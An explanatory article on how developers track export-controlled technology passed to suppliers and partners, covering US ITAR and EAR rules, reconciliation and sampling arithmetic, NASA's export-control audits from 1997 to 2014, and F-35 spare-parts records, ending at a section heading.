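# Tracking export-controlled technology passed on by suppliers and partners

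## What has to be tracked, and how tracking works

Export controls are laws that restrict sending certain goods, software and technical information to foreign countries or foreign people. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons, and civilian technology with military uses, away from rivals and embargoed states. Anything these laws cover is a controlled item, such as a missile, a satellite part, an advanced chip, chip-design software or a set of engineering drawings. If the law requires permission for an export, the government grants it through an export licence, which specifies the item, the recipient and the permitted use.

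The developer of a controlled item, meaning the organisation that designed or commissioned it, usually shares it with others. Space agencies send drawings to subcontractors, chip designers sell through server makers and resellers, air forces leave spare parts with the firms that repair their jets, and an AI laboratory may run its models on another company's machines. Any of these recipients can pass the item on, lose it or copy it. Diversion is the usual term for the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorised place, person or use.

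Tracking means trying to find out where the item is after the handover. A licence cannot replace tracking, because it sets out where the item may go but does not record where it went. How much a developer can find out depends partly on the law, which determines who must inform whom, and partly on methods taken from stock control and auditing.

### The two American regimes

American law is the usual starting point because it still applies to an item after the item has left the country. The State and Commerce Departments administer most of the controls. The State Department controls defence articles, meaning military goods and related technical data, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and lists them on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses,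 under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its list is the Commerce Control List. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department regulate nuclear reactors and nuclear materials separately.

Under BIS's *Part 734*, as in force in August 2026, Commerce's export rules (the EAR) apply to everything inside the United States and to every item of American origin wherever it is. They also apply to foreign-made goods with enough controlled American content, which usually means more than 25 per cent of the value, or more than 10 per cent if the goods are going to one of a few heavily sanctioned countries. For some items any amount is enough. The rules also cover certain foreign products that derive from American technology, including advanced AI chips bound for anywhere in the world, so a chip made in an Asian factory can need an American licence without ever having been in America.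 Part 734 still contains a similar rule for AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, though how much force that rule has is a separate matter. An item subject to the EAR may not need a licence, depending on what it is, where it is going and who will use it.

The State Department has no general percentage threshold. A defence article normally stays under its control after somebody builds it into a larger product.

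Both departments count more than shipments abroad as exports. The State Department's definition, in the Federal Register's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), covers sending a defence article out of the country in any manner, handing one to a foreign embassy in Washington, performing a defence service for a foreigner anywhere, and releasing technical data to a foreign person inside the United States. The last of these is called a deemed export because the law treats the information as having gone to the person's own country. Commerce applies the same idea to technology and to source code, the human-readable text of a program, but not to object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. Under the Commerce rules, a foreign engineer in California therefore receives a deemed export by reading a controlled program's source code, but not by merely running the program.

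The State and Commerce departments differ on which country receives the information. Suppose an engineer was once a Chinese citizen, later became a Canadian, and now works in Texas on a temporary visa. If her employer shows her technical data from the Munitions List, the State Department treats that as an export to both China and Canada. It counts every country where a person has ever held citizenship, plus any where the person is now a permanent resident. Commerce counts only the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so showing her technology from its list would be an export to Canada alone. If she becomes a permanent resident of the United States, the Commerce rule no longer applies to her, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports* guidance.

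A re-export is the movement of an item from one foreign country to another, or the release of technical information in one foreign country to a national of a different foreign country. The rules also cover a change of user or use within a single foreign country, which the State Department calls a "retransfer" and the Commerce Department calls an "in-country transfer." These changes are the hardest to detect because the item doesn't go through customs, as when a licensed customer sells a server to a firm across town.

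Information is harder to track because it can be released without a shipment or a document. Under both regimes, a release occurs when a foreign visitor learns controlled technical information by looking at equipment or from a conversation. Neither department counts sending or storing unclassified data abroad as an export if the data is under strong end-to-end encryption and nobody deliberately stores it in a country on a barred list. Giving a foreign person the key that makes controlled data readable does require permission. A company's export records can therefore be legally complete without listing any of the foreign machines that hold encrypted copies.

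### Who answers for a shipment

BIS's *Responsibilities of parties to the transaction* requires the exporter to determine whether a shipment needs a licence and to obtain one if it does. The exporter is normally the "US principal party in interest". AESDirect's *U.S. Principal Party in Interest (USPPI) Overview*, a guide from the government's old export-filing service, defines this as the person in the United States who gets the primary benefit of the transaction. That is generally the seller or the manufacturer. Hiring a freight forwarder or another agent does not in itself transfer the responsibility. When the government revised these rules in 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA, now BIS) said it wanted every transaction to have a party clearly responsible for the licence.

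The rules make an exception for what they call routed exports. A foreign buyer can declare in writing that it takes on the licensing decision, and its agent in the United States then becomes the exporter. The seller only has to provide the item's classification, or enough technical detail to work it out, when the buyer asks, and to pass on anything it knows that would affect the licence decision. A manufacturer can therefore sell a controlled item abroad without applying for the licence itself.

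This scheme does not include the organisation that commissioned the work. If a space agency pays a company to build an instrument, and the company sends drawings to a supplier in another country, the company is the exporter. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed in NASA's Oversight and Monitoring of Small Business Contractor Transfers* (2009) states that NASA is "not directly responsible for a contractor's compliance with export regulations", although a contractor that the government fines or bars from trade may be unable to deliver what NASA ordered.

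For tracking, this division matters more than the penalties do. The contractor has a duty to the government to get its licences right, but the Commerce rule on the responsibilities of the parties does not require it to tell the customer who commissioned the item that the item has shipped, even though that customer may well be the party that most wants to know where it went. A developer that sells directly can track the first leg more easily, because it is the exporter and knows the buyer. Anything the buyer does next is the buyer's own transaction, and the same rule requires the buyer to comply with the EAR in its own right.

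### The tracking cycle

A developer that wants to know where its suppliers and partners send controlled technology has to set up its own tracking. This involves six steps: classifying the item, listing it, binding the supplier by contract, recording each transfer, reconciling the records with a count, and checking the item at its destination. Export law requires some of this work, and the rest is ordinary good practice.

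Classifying an item means deciding which control list, and which entry on that list, covers it. Under the State Department's *Purpose and Definitions*, the opening part of the ITAR, the exporter first checks the Munitions List for an entry that names the item, then for a catch-all entry that covers parts "specially designed" for military equipment. If neither fits, the exporter turns to the Commerce list. The buyer's civilian or military purpose does not by itself determine the classification. An exporter in doubt can ask the State Department for a ruling. The department must give a preliminary response within ten working days, and an exporter still without a final answer after 45 days may ask for faster handling.

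If a developer puts an item in the wrong export-control category, the error can pass to everyone who handles the item later. Even if every later record is accurate, the item can still go where it should not. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a study by the auditors of the US Congress, traces one such error from a manufacturer through a supplier and a contractor to NASA, which sent radiation-hardened electronics to Russia without the required State Department licence.

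Once the developer has classified the item, it needs to enter it in a system of record, the single register that an organisation treats as the authoritative account of what it owns and where it is. Hardware would naturally have one line per serial number, while the entry for a drawing or a program would give the version and the names of everyone who has received it. The State Department's arms-export office recommends, but does not require, that companies have a method to identify and account for all their ITAR items, including technical data, as the NASA Office of Inspector General noted. Export law has long required exporters to keep a file on each export for at least five years. But in 1999 GAO observed that the law did not require a summary of these files, and NASA's space station office could not readily produce a full list of what it had sent to its partners without licences. The individual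 files show what left on a given day, but someone has to combine them to find out what is abroad now.

When a supplier does the shipping, the developer's right to information comes mainly from the contract. The contract can require the supplier to ask before passing the item on, keep records by serial number, impose the same terms on its own subcontractors and let inspectors in. NASA's standard clauses in 2009 required less. One restated contractors' duty to obey export law. Another, for contracts of $500,000 or more unless officials waived it, classed an illegal technology transfer as a major breach of security that the contractor had to report. This kind of clause is limited because it relies on whoever committed the breach to report it.

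A transfer record lists the item, the quantity, the date, the sender, the recipient and the licence or exception that allowed the transfer. For many physical exports the government also receives an electronic filing, and BIS holds the person who submits it responsible for its truth, accuracy and completeness. Although the filing sits in an official database, it contains only what the exporter or its agent reported. A conversation with a foreign visitor or a sale within a foreign city leaves no customs entry.

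Reconciliation compares the items listed in the records with a physical count, as the worked example below shows. An end-use check, which is a visit or inquiry to confirm that the authorised user has the item, ends one cycle and starts the next. A check after delivery is also called a post-shipment verification. Under Part 734, US Commerce officials may carry out these checks abroad, but must act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible. Only the government has this power, so a chip designer that wants its own staff to walk through a customer's data centre needs the customer's consent, preferably in the contract of sale.

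### Reconciling a stock

Suppose a contractor's warehouse holds 400 units of a controlled part at the start of the year. During the year it receives 1,000 more and ships 850 on to authorised users. At the end of the year someone counts 530 on the shelves. The sum has two lines:

expected stock = opening stock + received − shipped = 400 + 1,000 − 850 = 550

unexplained = expected stock − counted stock = 550 − 530 = 20

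Twenty units are unexplained, about 3.6 per cent of what should be there. Theft would leave the same gap as a clerk sending 20 units to a legitimate customer and forgetting to record the shipment.

The method assumes that somebody records every movement, and that an item that leaves is no longer there. When movements are recorded wrongly or not at all, the errors can add up or cancel out. If a delivery of 20 units arrived without an entry and 20 other units went missing in the same year, the count would still be 550 and the books would balance. A dishonest holder can also hide 20 missing units by recording 870 units as shipped instead of 850. Counting by serial number helps because an unlisted unit can't then stand in for a missing one. It also helps to match each shipment against the recipient's own record of receipt. The 850 units that left this warehouse should appear in other people's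 books, so a shipment that no recipient acknowledges is a discrepancy, just as a unit missing from the warehouse is.

Reconciliation assumes that an item is missing from its original place once someone has taken it. This is true of aircraft parts and servers, but not of anything that people can copy. If an employee sends a file to an outsider, the original stays in place and the next morning's count is unchanged. Reconciliation can still be somewhat useful for information if it counts the people with access or the volume of data leaving a network, but it cannot show that a file exists in only one place.

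### Checking a sample

Counting everything is expensive when the items are scattered across customers and countries, so inspectors often look at a sample. Say that a developer's register shows 1,000 servers at a customer's sites and that 50 of them are in fact gone. An inspector picks 30 entries from the register at random and asks to see those machines. Each pick has a 95 per cent chance of landing on a server that is present. The chance that all 30 do so is about 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times, or 21 per cent, which leaves

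chance of finding at least one gap ≈ 1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79

or 79 per cent. (The inspector does not visit the same server twice, so the exact odds are very slightly better, but the answer still rounds to 79.) In general, if a share *p* of the items is missing and the inspector examines *n* of them, the chance is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Raising it to 95 per cent in this example takes 59 inspections, roughly double the work.

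Sampling is much less likely to detect small losses. If 5 of 1,000 servers are missing, the same 30 visits have only about a 14 per cent chance of finding a gap, and if one server is missing the chance is 3 per cent. Sampling therefore suits a developer that worries about bulk diversion, but it is close to useless where one lost item would be a disaster. Even a clean result doesn't rule out a large loss, because with 50 servers missing, about one such round of visits in five would find nothing wrong.

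All of these figures assume that the sample is random and that a server's identity cannot be faked. If the customer chooses which 30 machines to present, it will choose from the 950 it still has, and the chance of discovery falls to zero. The same happens if it can move a label from one server to another, or truck a server overnight from a site the inspector has already visited to the next one. If the customer replaces every missing server with an imitation that fools the inspector half the time, the chance that a single check exposes a gap falls from 5 per cent to 2.5, and the chance over 30 checks falls from 79 per cent to about 53.

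### When tracking is reliable

The reliability of a tracking method depends on whether the developer learns of a transfer (detection), how soon it learns (delay), and whether it learns from a source other than the party that made the transfer (independence). A method can do well on one of these criteria and fail another. For example, if a contractor telephones the day after a mistaken shipment, the developer learns of the transfer with almost no delay, but not from an independent source.

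Independence matters mainly when someone diverts an item on purpose, because that person often also writes the records. Most suppliers are honest and most errors are innocent, but without an outside source the developer cannot estimate how good its detection is. A year with no reported diversions could mean that nothing went wrong or that a supplier hid everything. The outside source could be a government inspector, a receipt from a recipient who is not involved in the diversion, or a signal from the item itself that the holder cannot forge.

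How much a delay matters depends on what the developer could still do when it learned of the loss. In the warehouse example, if the contractor's own staff counted the units once a year, the developer might learn of the loss almost a year after it happened, and only if the contractor chose to report it. An outside auditor who counted every quarter would cut the wait to about three months and make the count independent of the contractor. But the developer would still know only that 20 units were unaccounted for. To learn whether anyone had transferred them, and to whom, it would have to trace them by serial number beyond the warehouse.

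## NASA and its contractors, 1997 to 2014

NASA depends on other organisations for most of its work. In the 2008 financial year it committed $16.8 billion to contracts, about 83 per cent of its spending, according to its internal watchdog, the NASA Office of Inspector General (NASA OIG). NASA was also building the International Space Station with 15 other countries, under agreements that required it to hand over hardware, software and technical data. NASA OIG and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) repeatedly examined NASA's export controls between 1999 and 2014. Their findings show how much NASA knew about where its technology had gone.

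NASA was slow to develop export controls for the space station. GAO noted in 1999 that NASA had no formal export policy when the station programme began in 1984, and that NASA's 1991 plan had no procedure for deciding whether an export needed a licence. Export control became more pressing when Russia joined in 1993. NASA published an agency-wide export control programme in 1995, but its plan for the station was still a draft in November 1999, after five years of work. Staff and contractors had instructions to follow the draft in the meantime.

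### The parts sent to Russia

In January 1997 NASA shipped radiation-hardened electronic parts to Russia for use in the space station. They were microcircuit optical couplers, according to Aviation Week's *NASA illegally exported technology for Space Station, GAO reports*. An optical coupler passes a signal between two circuits as light, so the circuits need no electrical connection. Hardening lets it keep working under radiation that would disrupt an ordinary component. The parts were on the Munitions List, so NASA needed a State Department licence, which it did not have.

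GAO traced the mistake to the manufacturer, which did not know that its parts were on the Munitions List and wrongly told a parts supplier that they were classified at the lowest level of control. The supplier concluded that the parts could go to Russia without a licence. A NASA contractor relied on this conclusion, and NASA relied on the contractor. Under NASA policy, staff had to classify such material themselves or make sure that the contractor had done it properly, but they did neither.

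Four organisations had therefore relied on one incorrect classification when handling the parts. Matching records are reassuring only if the organisations classified the parts independently. Here each had taken the classification from the one before it, so comparing their paperwork would probably not have exposed the error.

The part's name would not have shown which department had to approve the export either. Between April 1995 and May 1999, the Commerce Department granted NASA several licences, including one to send radiation-hardened optical couplers to Russia for two of the station's modules. GAO lists that licence but doesn't explain how those couplers differed from the ones that needed State Department approval. Someone with the technical specification and a good knowledge of both control lists had to decide, and in this case nobody at NASA did.

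NASA learned of its mistake by accident about 18 months later. An American company affiliated with a Russian one applied to the State Department for a licence to export the same parts, this time to support Mir, Russia's older space station. In its application, the company mentioned NASA's earlier shipment and wrongly stated that NASA had obtained a licence for it. In June 1998 the State Department sent the application to NASA for comment. NASA's reviewers noticed the problem, and the agency opened an investigation.

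The discovery depended on events outside NASA's control: another company had to want the same parts, know that they required a licence and mention NASA's shipment, and the State Department had to ask NASA for its opinion. If the manufacturer had given that company the same advice it gave NASA's supplier, the company would have seen no reason to apply for a licence. The State Department's licensing process provided independent information only because an unrelated company happened to apply. None of NASA's own procedures would have revealed the problem by any particular date.

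NASA then tried to find out where the parts were. It reminded the Russian Space Agency and the Russian company holding them that the parts were only for use in Russian-built components of the International Space Station, and that nobody could transfer them without NASA's written approval. The company replied that it had accounted for every part, and listed where each one was and how it was being used. GAO says NASA accepted this answer in good faith. The only count was the company's own, though nothing in GAO's account suggests that it was false.

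In July 1999 NASA told the State Department about two changes to its procedure. A manufacturer's export office, rather than its sales office, would have to confirm the classification of commercially available items, and a NASA manager would have to take part directly in the classification before an export went ahead. The manager's involvement seems more valuable. An export office probably knows the control lists better than a sales office does, but it is still part of the manufacturer, and its mistakes would reach later recipients as easily as before unless someone at NASA checked the classification.

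### Exports without licences

The couplers were hard to find in the records because NASA had exported them as items that needed no licence. Licensed exports for the station were few and easy to look up. GAO counted nine individual licences from the Commerce Department between April 1995 and May 1999 (six for Russia, two for Italy and one for Germany) and could compare NASA's list with Commerce's database. The State Department had issued none.

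In May 1996 Commerce had also given NASA a special comprehensive licence, which let the agency and named contractors ship a range of approved items without applying each time. NASA used it once, to test the procedure, by sending an electrical power system to Japan and getting it back within 30 days. NASA officials said that the list of technologies in the licence needed to be re-evaluated and that applying for an individual licence was easier than amending the comprehensive one.

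NASA sent many other things abroad without a licence, under exceptions in the Commerce rules or because the rules required none. GAO's examples from 1998 include a laptop, a bar code reader, a Nikon camera lens, handrails for training astronauts and a spacesuit control assembly. Most of these items were presumably harmless. But if somebody wrongly decides that an item needs no licence, it goes abroad in the same way, and no government official reviews it first.

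The station office therefore needed a ready list of these exports, but GAO found that it had none. NASA's field centres, which run its programmes, had kept a file on each export since 1995, but nobody had summarised the files. GAO thought a central database would provide a cross-check on later classification decisions and help NASA, State and Commerce review the agency's compliance. The station office and the Johnson Space Center in Houston were building one.

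Such a database can catch some classification errors. If two centres have exported the same component and only one treated it as a munition, a search for the part number shows the conflict, and someone can find out which centre was right. The search finds nothing if both centres copied the manufacturer's mistake, because their entries agree. Either way, the database would have shortened the work on the couplers after June 1998, since NASA could have looked up in one place every shipment of the part and every other part whose classification came from the same manufacturer.

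NASA had also not identified all the controlled technologies in its major programmes and kept no catalogue of its export classifications, according to GAO's summary of NASA OIG's *NASA Control of Export-Controlled Technologies* (1999), an audit published eight months before GAO's own report. The inspector general warned that NASA might therefore lack adequate control over unlicensed transfers. The audit recommended a catalogue open to all NASA installations, better training, and qualified people to carry out the yearly internal audits. NASA agreed and asked each centre to send headquarters copies of its export classifications.

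Even NASA's agreements with foreign partners were hard to find. The agency had about 3,500 international agreements in May 1999. NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2000), which covers the six months to March 2000, states that more than a fifth of the agreements listed in NASA's database were missing from the library that should have held them. The space station agreements were in neither the library nor the database, so an official checking what a station partner had promised about American technology would have had to look elsewhere.

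### Checking that the checks worked

The Commerce Department reviewed NASA's export controls in June 1998, the month the coupler shipment came to light. It judged them adequate overall, but noted that NASA had no formal procedure to ensure that its exports were at the recipients' sites and being used as intended. Commerce recommended that NASA develop a way to verify the destination of certain items. NASA did so, but GAO pointed out that the new procedures covered where an item was and not how the recipient was using it.

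GAO acknowledged that the partners had signed memorandums of understanding committing them to the terms of the exports, but thought that NASA also needed some assurance that they were keeping to those terms. The couplers that NASA had sent for the International Space Station show why such assurance might have been needed. Another exporter wanted to send the same parts for Mir, so an inspector who found a coupler at the right Russian company would still not have known which station it was for.

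NASA's rules required its centres to audit their own export controls every year and to send headquarters a written account of the methods, findings and recommendations. The Johnson Space Center, which handled a large volume of station exports, sent little more than completed checklists for 1997 and 1998. In both years, the auditors marked that the centre was following the Commerce Department's record-keeping rules, but did not explain how they knew. They should have checked the documents for a sample of exports, as NASA's guidance required. NASA OIG separately found that the centre's auditor had not reviewed any of the station exports.

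GAO recommended that NASA make these audits detailed enough to reveal weaknesses. GAO's web page for the report now lists the recommendation as implemented, and refers to a memorandum of 10 December 1999, five weeks after the report, in which NASA gave its centres interim guidance for that year's audit. The memorandum is evidence that NASA issued better instructions, but it does not show that the auditors at Johnson began opening files.

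### What the contractors exported

NASA itself exported the couplers, although the error came from its suppliers. Contractors working for NASA also exported controlled technology themselves, and the agency knew less about those exports. In 2000, NASA OIG told Congress that the export, programme and contracting staff inspectors had questioned at three centres (Goddard, Johnson and Marshall) could not readily identify the types or amounts of controlled technology that contractors were exporting with NASA's money.

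The main reason was that NASA's contracts did not require contractors to tell the agency when they needed an export licence for a NASA programme, or when they shipped something under one. NASA's export policies also did not define its responsibility for overseeing such exports. Export law did not require contractors to notify NASA either, so they could comply fully with the law without NASA knowing about their licences or shipments.

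The inspector general recommended that NASA write three requirements into its contracts, where appropriate: a plan for obtaining the necessary licences, a list of the licences obtained and a periodic report of what the contractor had shipped under them. NASA agreed. The reports would have let NASA compare shipments with the licences on file at State and Commerce. Because contractors would have been reporting on their own exports, the reports would have been weak evidence against a dishonest one, but most contractors had no reason to lie.

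Later in 2000, NASA OIG's *Contractor Exports of Controlled Technologies* examined three large contractors directly: TRW's space and electronics business, Lockheed Martin's Michoud operation and Boeing's space and communications group. TRW and Lockheed Martin had adequate export control programmes. Boeing, the station's prime contractor (the firm that holds the main contract and hires subcontractors), could not readily produce its records of controlled exports. The inspectors reviewed six station licences that NASA had obtained. Under two of them, Boeing may have shipped items that the licence did not cover. Aviation Week's *NASA IG says Boeing may have violated export laws on Station* reported that shipments to Russia and Japan were involved.

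NASA's managers questioned whether some of these examples were violations. The inspectors stood by them, arguing that violations were possible because the managers' explanations differed from one another and the supporting documents were inconsistent, according to NASA OIG's summary for Congress. They did not claim to have proved that Boeing broke the law. Their position seems reasonable, but it also shows how little could be established from the records. NASA's biggest station contractor had made the shipments under licences that NASA itself had obtained, yet two NASA offices could not agree on whether the shipments were legal.

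NASA accepted the inspectors' two recommendations. It agreed to make Boeing set up a proper export control programme before the company could use NASA's licences for the station again, and to review the export controls of Boeing and its subcontractors periodically.

Another audit from the same six months covered government property held by contractors, whether export-controlled or not. NASA could oversee such property itself or delegate the job to Defense Department agencies. For property worth more than $1.9 billion, the delegation was incomplete, and NASA OIG concluded that NASA had no assurance that anyone was managing it appropriately. NASA OIG did not report that any of this property was missing, but NASA could not reconcile contractors' stock without first deciding who should count it.

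In December 2000, NASA OIG sent the House majority leader, Richard Armey, a letter he had requested on NASA's ten most serious management challenges. The letter listed security controls on sensitive technology among its concerns about international agreements, and oversight of both prime contractors and subcontractors among its concerns about procurement (NASA OIG, 2000). Congress also passed a law that year requiring the inspector general to audit NASA's compliance with export controls annually (NASA OIG, *NASA's Compliance with Federal Export Control Laws*, 2007).

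### Thirteen contracts

Of the later audits, the one published in 2009 looked most closely at what happened on contractors' premises. The inspectors searched the federal procurement database for active NASA contracts worth more than $500,000, in industries such as missile and spacecraft manufacturing, performed away from NASA's sites. They limited the search to contracts administered by Goddard, Marshall or Kennedy for work in California, Massachusetts or Florida. They found 15 that seemed to involve controlled technology and dropped two after reading them. The remaining 13 were with ten contractors: four large corporations, two universities and four small companies in federal research programmes for small business. The inspectors visited all ten between November 2007 and May 2009.

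The corporations and universities generally had adequate procedures. Two of the corporations employed only American citizens and escorted all foreign visitors. Another kept part of a building free of ITAR material, and its foreign employees worked there on a separate computer network. The universities kept the technical data for their contracts on computers outside the campus network and let only authorised people use them. These six organisations had the licences they needed, and knew that the State Department requires makers and exporters of defence articles to register with it.

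All four small companies had weaknesses. Three had no export control plan and gave their staff no training. They watched for physical shipments but overlooked deemed exports, such as showing controlled data to a foreign employee. The manager in charge of export compliance at one company did not know what a deemed export was. The chief operating officer of another immediately realized, when inspectors explained the idea, that the company was at risk because nobody checked its trade-show presentations for controlled data.

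Physical security was poor at two of them. One company was developing polymers that the military could use in body armour, and the only precaution the inspectors could identify was that staff locked the front doors at the end of the day. The other made optical sensors to detect leaks during rocket launches. It did not restrict what its foreign employees could see, and at least two of them, a Chinese citizen and an Indian citizen, had access to the data. The NASA Office of Inspector General asked Defense Department specialists to classify the data. They concluded that at least the Commerce Department controlled it, and that the State Department might too, depending on how the finished product was used. The auditors passed the case to the office's investigators to find out whether the company had broken the law.

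NASA probably would not have learned of this without a visit. No item had left the building, and the company kept no record that could have led NASA to ask about it, because it did not consider an employee reading a file to be a transfer.

The inspectors also asked the people involved whether their contracts contained technology that might be export-controlled. For NASA, they asked the five technical representatives who managed the small companies' contracts. The inspectors thought all of these contracts contained such technology.

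| Who answered | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA technical representatives (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Small contractors (4) | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The only representative who answered yes managed a contract whose holder answered no. The inspectors found no evidence that NASA's contracting officer had told the company otherwise, and the representative said that his oversight did not cover export compliance. The contract's clause about export licences did not help identify controlled work, because NASA put the same clause in every contract except those with foreign entities.

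None of the four small companies had registered with the State Department or knew that registration could be required. Anyone who manufactures or exports defence articles, even once, must register, which is how the government learns which firms do this work. Some of the four may not have needed to, since the inspectors said only that each product fell under either the State or the Commerce rules. Any firm that did need to register was missing from the State Department's list, and NASA was not tracking it either.

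### Why the 2009 audit gives no failure rate

All four small companies inspected were weak, but that does not show that all, or even most, of NASA's small contractors were. The inspectors chose contracts that were likely to involve controlled technology, in three states and under three NASA centres. That is a sensible way to look for problems with limited staff, but a small company writing ordinary software for NASA in Ohio had no chance of selection, and the visits do not show how such a company would have done.

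Even if the inspectors had chosen contractors at random, the small number of visits would leave the results uncertain. If half of all small contractors had weak procedures, the probability that four random picks would all be weak is 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent, so the result would be unusual but not very surprising. The good result for the larger organisations is even less conclusive. If a quarter of them had weak procedures, the probability that six random picks would miss every weak one is 0.75^6, or 18 per cent.

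An earlier audit found that in 2000 Boeing, one of NASA's largest contractors, could not readily produce its export records. A large contractor may have a compliance department and a fence, which the 2009 inspectors could observe on a visit, but still be unable to say what it shipped.

"Weakness" also covered very different problems. A company that employs only Americans but has no written plan has a procedural fault, whereas the sensor company had apparently released controlled data to two foreign nationals. Only one of the four small companies had a known release of that kind. Even if someone had calculated a rate of weak procedures, NASA could not have used it to work out how often technology had actually reached someone who should not have had it.

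The finding about small companies has some support from outside NASA. The inspectors cited a 2006 GAO report on companies across government, which found that smaller businesses in advanced technology were less aware of their duties to protect controlled information. GAO also found that State and Commerce did not aim their training at the companies where violations were most likely. The Pentagon shared the concern about contractors. Department of Defense OIG's *Export-Controlled Technology at Contractor, University, and Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2004) preceded NASA's audit by five years, and in March 2009 the Defense Department was still drafting the final version of an export control clause for its own contracts. NASA was therefore probably not alone in finding contractors difficult to oversee, but these sources do not compare its performance with that of other agencies.

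### NASA's objection to compliance plans

The inspectors wanted NASA to require each contractor whose work involved controlled technology to submit an export compliance plan when it received the contract. The contractor would also have to report major breaches of safety or security, including actual or suspected illegal transfers, as a contract deliverable, an item owed to NASA like a test result or a prototype. The contracts already required contractors to report major breaches, but when no report arrived, there might have been no breach, or nobody might have recognised one. If the report had been a deliverable, a contracting officer could have noticed that it was missing.

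NASA's head of procurement agreed only in part. He accepted that small contractors should know and obey the rules, but thought it more appropriate to change the wording of solicitations, the documents in which NASA invites companies to bid. NASA would use the new wording to tell bidders which department to contact with questions, direct them to register where necessary and remind them to report breaches.

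His view has some merit. Three of the four companies did not believe that their contracts involved controlled technology, and a company that believes this cannot write a useful plan until it has more information. But under the new wording, NASA would give information to the contractor and get none back, so it would know no more than before about who had access to its technology. The inspectors' proposal also had a weakness. Somebody had to decide which contracts involved controlled technology before the requirement could apply, and only one of NASA's five representatives had recognised that his did.

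NASA had agreed to something similar nine years earlier, when it accepted a recommendation that contractors submit licensing plans and periodic reports of their exports. Yet in 2009 the NASA Office of Inspector General found that procurement officials did not monitor exports when administering the small companies' contracts. The inspectors considered the new wording an acceptable response, but kept their recommendation open until they could check whether more small contractors were complying.

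### The missing inventory in 2014

In April 2014 GAO published another review of NASA's export controls, after allegations of violations at the Ames and Langley research centres and after controlled technical data appeared on NASA's website. The auditors interviewed officials at headquarters and at all ten centres, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They found that neither headquarters nor the centres' export administrators had a comprehensive inventory of the types and location of NASA's controlled technologies. NASA had told GAO 15 years earlier that it planned a central catalogue.

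Headquarters officials agreed that identifying the technologies would be useful, but said that existing measures, such as screening foreign nationals, were enough to manage the risk and that they lacked the resources to do more. Their argument is worth considering, because much of what NASA has to protect is information, and no inventory would show every copy. Controlling who gets access may well be more practical than tracking each document. NASA is also legally required to spread knowledge of its work as widely as practical, so its staff publish many technical papers.

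But the auditors had found failures in screening. For four months in 2013, one centre let foreign nationals on a major programme sponsor other foreign nationals, a role that included deciding access rights for themselves and others. Some centres had released technical papers without the export review that NASA's procedures required. NASA OIG had already found uneven control of visitors in 2000, when it compared Ames, Goddard, Johnson and Langley. The centres differed in which foreign visitors they controlled, what background checks they ran and how they escorted people on site. Screening also depends on some kind of list of where controlled technology is, because guards and network administrators can't otherwise keep visitors away from it.

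NASA's export administrators were best placed to work out which technology was controlled, but they did not always have the standing to insist on their decisions. Seven of the ten were at least three levels below the director of their centre, and three of the seven told GAO that this made their job harder. A branch chief at one centre said that he went to the administrator's superior when he disliked a decision. Some administrators had reversed their decisions after feeling pressure from management. Such pressure raises doubts about the 1999 remedy, because a NASA employee's check of a classification is independent only if the employee can refuse to change the result.

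In March 2013, NASA's administrator restricted visits by foreign nationals and told every centre to assess its compliance. By June, six centres had identified corrections to make. Two had set dates for completing them, and one planned to check afterwards whether they had worked.

GAO recommended that NASA use existing sources, such as counterintelligence assessments, to identify the technologies that foreign governments were seeking, and then have each centre's export administrator identify and manage the types and locations of those technologies. Three administrators had already begun doing something similar. This approach gives a small staff a list short enough to keep up to date, but the list is not a complete inventory and would have missed the couplers in 1997 unless someone had thought of them as a target.

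NASA accepted all of GAO's recommendations. GAO, NASA's inspector general and the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that had also studied NASA's handling of foreign nationals, made 40 recommendations in total. The inspector general later opened another audit to assess whether NASA had carried them out. In April 2016, according to GAO, NASA's leaders were reviewing a survey of the export administrators' workload that had found possible resource shortages at the centres. In a self-assessment that NASA began in December 1998, the Johnson Space Center and the station office had already complained that they had too few people to classify exports.

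## F-35 spare parts in contractors' hands

NASA often did not know what its contractors were exporting. The US Defense Department has a similar problem with spare parts for the F-35, a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds. The department owns the parts, but its contractors keep the main records. When GAO examined this arrangement in 2023, it was auditing the government's accounts, not its export controls. The findings still matter for tracking because the department can't tell whether parts have gone abroad without permission if it doesn't know where they are.

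### The shared pool

Countries that fly the F-35 pay for access to a shared stock of spare parts, the global spares pool, but do not own the parts. The price depends partly on how many jets they have and how many hours they plan to fly. In 2023 the pool served the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, seven partner countries and other foreign buyers, according to GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023). It holds parts ranging from engines and landing gear to bolts.

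The Defense Department owns each part until a mechanic fits it to an aircraft, when it becomes the property of the aircraft's owner. Ownership returns to the department when the part comes off. For example, Australia owns a tyre while it is on an Australian jet, and the department owns it again when a mechanic removes it, worn out.

The pool has two prime contractors as managers, Lockheed Martin for the aircraft and Pratt & Whitney for the engines. GAO counted more than 50 other facilities that held parts the government had already accepted. These included subcontractors' sites, military bases in the United States and abroad, foreign partners' facilities and Defense Logistics Agency depots.

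### Why the owner had no register

The department did not originally intend to own the pool. The programme's founders made the prime contractors responsible for the parts, and the contractors tracked them in their own systems. In 2012 the programme's steering board declared that the US government held title to any part not installed on an aircraft. But the department made no plan to take over the records, so the contractors continued to keep them.

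GAO's *F-35 Aircraft Sustainment* (2019) reported that the department had spent billions of dollars on parts but did not have complete records of what it had bought, where the parts were or what they had cost. The F-35 Joint Program Office began a physical inventory in financial year 2019 to build its own records. Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Lost Track of Millions of Dollars in Spare Parts* reported that in August 2021 the office said it was on track to have a system of record by the end of 2022. But the inventory was still under way in December 2022. After spending about $12 million on it, the office could not give GAO the total quantity, cost or locations of the parts.

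A contractor could check its records against the parts it held, but the office had no figures of its own to compare with either. It therefore relied on contractors to find and report losses, and it could not verify the reported numbers or detect losses that the contractors had missed or left out.

### The dispute over government-furnished property

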